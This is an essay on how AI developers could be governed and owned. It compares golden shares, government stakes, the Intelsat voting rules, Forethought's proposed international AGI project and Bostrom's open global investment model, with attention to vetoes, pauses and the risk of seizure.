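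Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, as the government's director and authorized an under secretary in the same department to exercise the vetoes. Both keep these roles while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The companies had announced that the government's director would be independent, but Shapiro is not independent of the president, though he may be independent of U.S. Steel.

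One director cannot outvote the others, so the vetoes matter more. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which had about 800 workers. The Associated Press article *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025) quotes the White House as saying it blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". U.S. Steel reversed its decision the same month, apparently before any formal veto. *Tools of Statecraft* says the workers would soon have lost their jobs, but the company had said it would not lay anyone off.

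The government could demand a golden share because Nippon Steel needed its approval for the purchase. A federal committee reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can attach conditions to them. Courts have little room to question a president's finding that a purchase threatens national security. *Tools of Statecraft* welcomes the golden share as a new tool that makes the company something like the government's agent. But no foreign company is buying OpenAI or Anthropic, so the government could not easily get a golden share in either this way. It would probably need the company's consent or a new law.

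### What governments own and ask for in AI

As of late 2026, no government was publicly known to have a golden share in a leading American AI developer. The closest precedent is in China, where a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, Reuters reported in August 2021. ByteDance owns TikTok and develops the Doubao AI models.

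In July 2026, the American government was in early talks about owning part of OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Sam Altman suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company if Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta gave similar stakes. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* values OpenAI's contribution at nearly $43 billion and says a public fund to hold the shares would probably need an act of Congress.

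Altman has not offered board positions with the shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed both board positions and a 50 percent stake, as Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, reports. The government's existing stake of nearly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel came without board seats, according to Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer that has received public support, according to Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*

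A government can stop a release without owning any shares. Engadget reports that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models in 2026 and later let the company restore it.

The White House has also asked companies to change how their boards work. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

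The accord does not change who elects the directors. Mark Zuckerberg's votes will still decide which directors are available to serve on Meta's committee, and the trust and the founders will still elect Anthropic's directors. An outside auditor could help by giving directors information that does not come only from managers. But the accord gives the government no board seat, veto or vote, so the government cannot use it to overrule a board that ignores an audit's unfavorable findings.

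### How Intelsat counted votes

Governments shared control of a technology through Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization founded in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. At first, each member's votes matched its share of the investment. The United States, represented by the private company Comsat, had 61 percent under the original quotas. Britain had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. Twelve other countries shared the remaining 9.9 percent.

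The United States held 61 percent of the votes in Intelsat, so it could have decided every question alone under simple majority rule. Intelsat therefore set a higher threshold for important decisions, such as which satellites to build and what to charge for using them. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points, so a proposal needed at least 73.5 percent.

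| Countries in favour | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, France, West Germany | 73.2 | Fails |
| United States, Britain, France | 75.5 | Passes |
| United States, Canada, Australia, Japan | 69.5 | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails |

For some decisions about building the network, the required margin fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the United States could then go ahead with their support even if every European member objected. No group could pass anything without the United States.

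Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites, so a country that sent more calls through them paid more and gained votes. No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the board's votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally.

If the governors could not agree unanimously, a major decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. A member with 40 percent of the votes could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a proposal.

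The American share fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s as other countries' traffic grew. But sharing votes did not bring in every major power. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries developed a rival network, Intersputnik (Bostrom, 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*).

### Forethought's international project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The paper defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

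The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. Its members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere without permission. The most important decisions would therefore pass from the companies' boards to a board of governors representing countries.

Forethought's proposal would have nine founding members and allocate votes according to equity. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would be founders because they already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, which Forethought hopes would make China more likely to join later.

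| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies, which could not vote | 23% |

Forethought would give the United States a majority of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone, because it thinks the country would not join otherwise. Major decisions would include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and setting limits on the values it is trained to follow. Forethought's summary requires two thirds of the votes for these decisions, plus the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Its draft treaty omits the second condition.

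The omission could remove the other countries' only check on the United States. If companies bought the entire 23 percent, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of at most 77 points, or at least 67.5 percent. It could then make every major decision alone under the draft treaty, while the rule in the summary would still require it to win over five of the other eight founders. In either case, the United States could veto anything, since the others could never have more than 48 points.

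Unlike at Intelsat, the American share would also not fall as other countries used the project more. Forethought wants new, permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. But amending the treaty would count as a major decision, so the United States could probably block terms that reduced its power.

Forethought adds technical safeguards to the voting rules. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down its data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founding country would also keep part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them.

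The main argument for the project is that a developer with no close rival could slow down at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months at a time. Forethought also thinks several democracies would be less likely than a single country to use AGI to establish a dictatorship. It wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought would accept that in exchange for more control over when to stop.

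The United States would share the costs, gain foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also pressure it by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

### Open global investment

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, would leave development to companies and let people and funds worldwide buy shares in them. His "open global investment" model could have one leading company or several. In his main example, the leader is a single American company with several share classes. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry a thousand.

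Anyone could buy Class A shares. Class B and C shares might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and founders could receive some of the Class C shares. A country and its citizens might together be able to own up to 20 percent of the company.

Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be widely distributed. But with a thousand votes per share, someone who owned just over 0.1 percent of the company could outvote all the other shareholders if they had only Class A shares. Limiting a country's ownership would therefore not be enough without also limiting its votes.

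The case for this model is largely practical. Company law and property rights already exist, whereas a treaty could take years to negotiate. Private investors could pay for development, and rival countries might compete less desperately if they owned part of the leading company. Governments would still regulate AI, and the host government could forbid a release or halt development until the company met the government's safety standards.

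Bostrom wrote in June 2025 that the AI industry already roughly resembled this model. Anthropic's listing moved the industry closer to it, since people in many countries can now buy the company's Class A shares. But those investors cannot elect a director without the founders' support, so they mostly get a claim on future profits.

### Whether wealth should decide the vote

The obvious objection to selling votes is that rich people get more of them. In response, Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare his model with an alternative, an American government project. The coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

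He estimates that ownership of the world's shares has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States owned an AGI project and every American had an equal stake in it, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because the other 95.8 percent of humanity would own none of it. By this measure, open investment would be slightly more equal than nationalization.

Bostrom's comparison assumes that votes in the company would be as widely spread as the world's shares, but supervoting stock would concentrate them. The richest 1 percent own almost half the world's wealth, so even with one vote per share they could come close to a majority by themselves. Americans would at least have equal votes in a national election. Bostrom's figures are a good reason not to treat one national government as representing humanity, but a weaker reason to let wealth decide the vote.

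Forethought's project also gives more votes to countries that invest more. Forethought concedes that the founding group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give several countries meaningful control.

### States that seize the company or stay outside

A government might stop honouring foreigners' votes once the company built something extremely valuable. Bostrom thinks an AGI company could be harder to protect from seizure than a defence contractor, because it might earn enormous profits while employing few people. He expects influential people who owned shares to oppose a seizure. The company could also put data centres abroad, or design them to shut down unless enough countries kept sending approval messages. Forethought's shutdown switches and divided weights serve the same purpose.

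These safeguards might make a seizure harder, but they would be much less useful once a government had a complete copy of the model and its own computers to run it on.

Neither proposal could guarantee that China would stop developing its own AI. Under Forethought's, countries that kept training frontier models without permission would be cut out of trade in AI, while the others would be offered access to the project's models and a share of the profits. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue, though perhaps with less urgency if they had invested in the American company.

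### Votes for unelected governments

Forethought chose democracies as founders partly because it expects them to compromise more and to demand checks on one another. But its project would invite China to join later, so an unelected government could buy some of the remaining votes.

Bostrom would encourage rival powers to buy shares from the start, because a country with a lawful way to take part has less reason for sabotage. With one vote per share, three governments that each held the maximum 20 percent would together have a majority. The danger of sabotage is a good reason to offer such governments a share of the profits, but it does not require giving them votes. Kalash suggests that governments could take non-voting stakes in AI companies.

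### Vetoes that keep development going

The threat of a veto kept a plant running at Granite City. If an AI company's charter had a similar rule against idling facilities, a president could stop its directors from shutting down a data centre they considered dangerous. A veto meant for safety should therefore cover releases and larger training runs, but not decisions to pause.

Forethought's voting rules make it hard to launch a model because they treat deployment as a major decision. They do not list pausing the training of a new model as one, so the United States could apparently refuse a pause by simple majority. The other founders might use the shutdown switches instead, but Forethought does not specify how many would have to agree. Forethought would also require a two-thirds vote to approve a policy on safe development. That policy could force a pause that the United States would otherwise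 refuse, depending on its terms.

Under open global investment, either the company or the host government could hold back a model. But the influential shareholders who are supposed to protect the company from seizure would also have a reason to oppose a government that ordered it to stop. Bostrom replies that AGI could affect shareholders in ways that matter more to them than profit, so they might accept some losses. They probably would if a catastrophe seemed likely, but they would be less willing to accept a three-month delay to check an ambiguous test result, because they would be sure of losing money and unsure of the danger.

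### Capture by a party and capture by investors

A golden share can give one person a veto, and the president also controls agencies that regulate the company and buy its products. The governing party could use these powers together to protect jobs before an election, or to punish a company whose executives had criticized it. Critics cited by Thubron worry that a government that both owned and regulated AI companies would have a conflict of interest. Trump has boasted that the government's Intel stake, which cost $8.9 billion, is worth more than $60 billion. A government that values such gains has a reason to oppose a delay that would lower the share price.

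Investors usually need more time and money to gain control than governments do, and listed companies have to disclose their largest shareholders. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. These asset managers have some reason to want caution, because they invest in nearly every large American company and would lose money if an AI accident damaged the wider economy. But they might still press for growth, and the public cannot vote them out.

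Capture by a governing party seems more dangerous while it lasts, because the party can use the powers of the state as well as its votes. One remedy would be to give a golden share to officials with fixed terms, limit it to safety decisions and require written reasons for each veto. State attorneys general already face a similar constraint, since they may have to persuade a court.

### People in countries without a vote

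A golden share gives foreigners nothing directly, although they might benefit if the American government used it to stop a dangerous release.

Forethought's plan would give countries in good standing access to some of the project's models, a promise that nobody would use its AI to violate their sovereignty, and a combined 10 percent of the equity. It would divide half of that equity equally among countries and half by population. Nigeria, with just under 3 percent of the world's people, would receive about 0.17 percent of the total equity if every country qualified. A board seat requires more than 1 percent of the investment, so Nigeria would have to invest in the project to get one.

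Bostrom's model would let Nigerians buy shares without waiting for their government. Charities, religious organizations and public funds could buy shares for people who had no savings and let those people decide how to vote. Without such help, many would get no shares, because one Anthropic share cost $83 at the offering, nearly four weeks' income for someone at the World Bank's extreme-poverty line of $3 a day.
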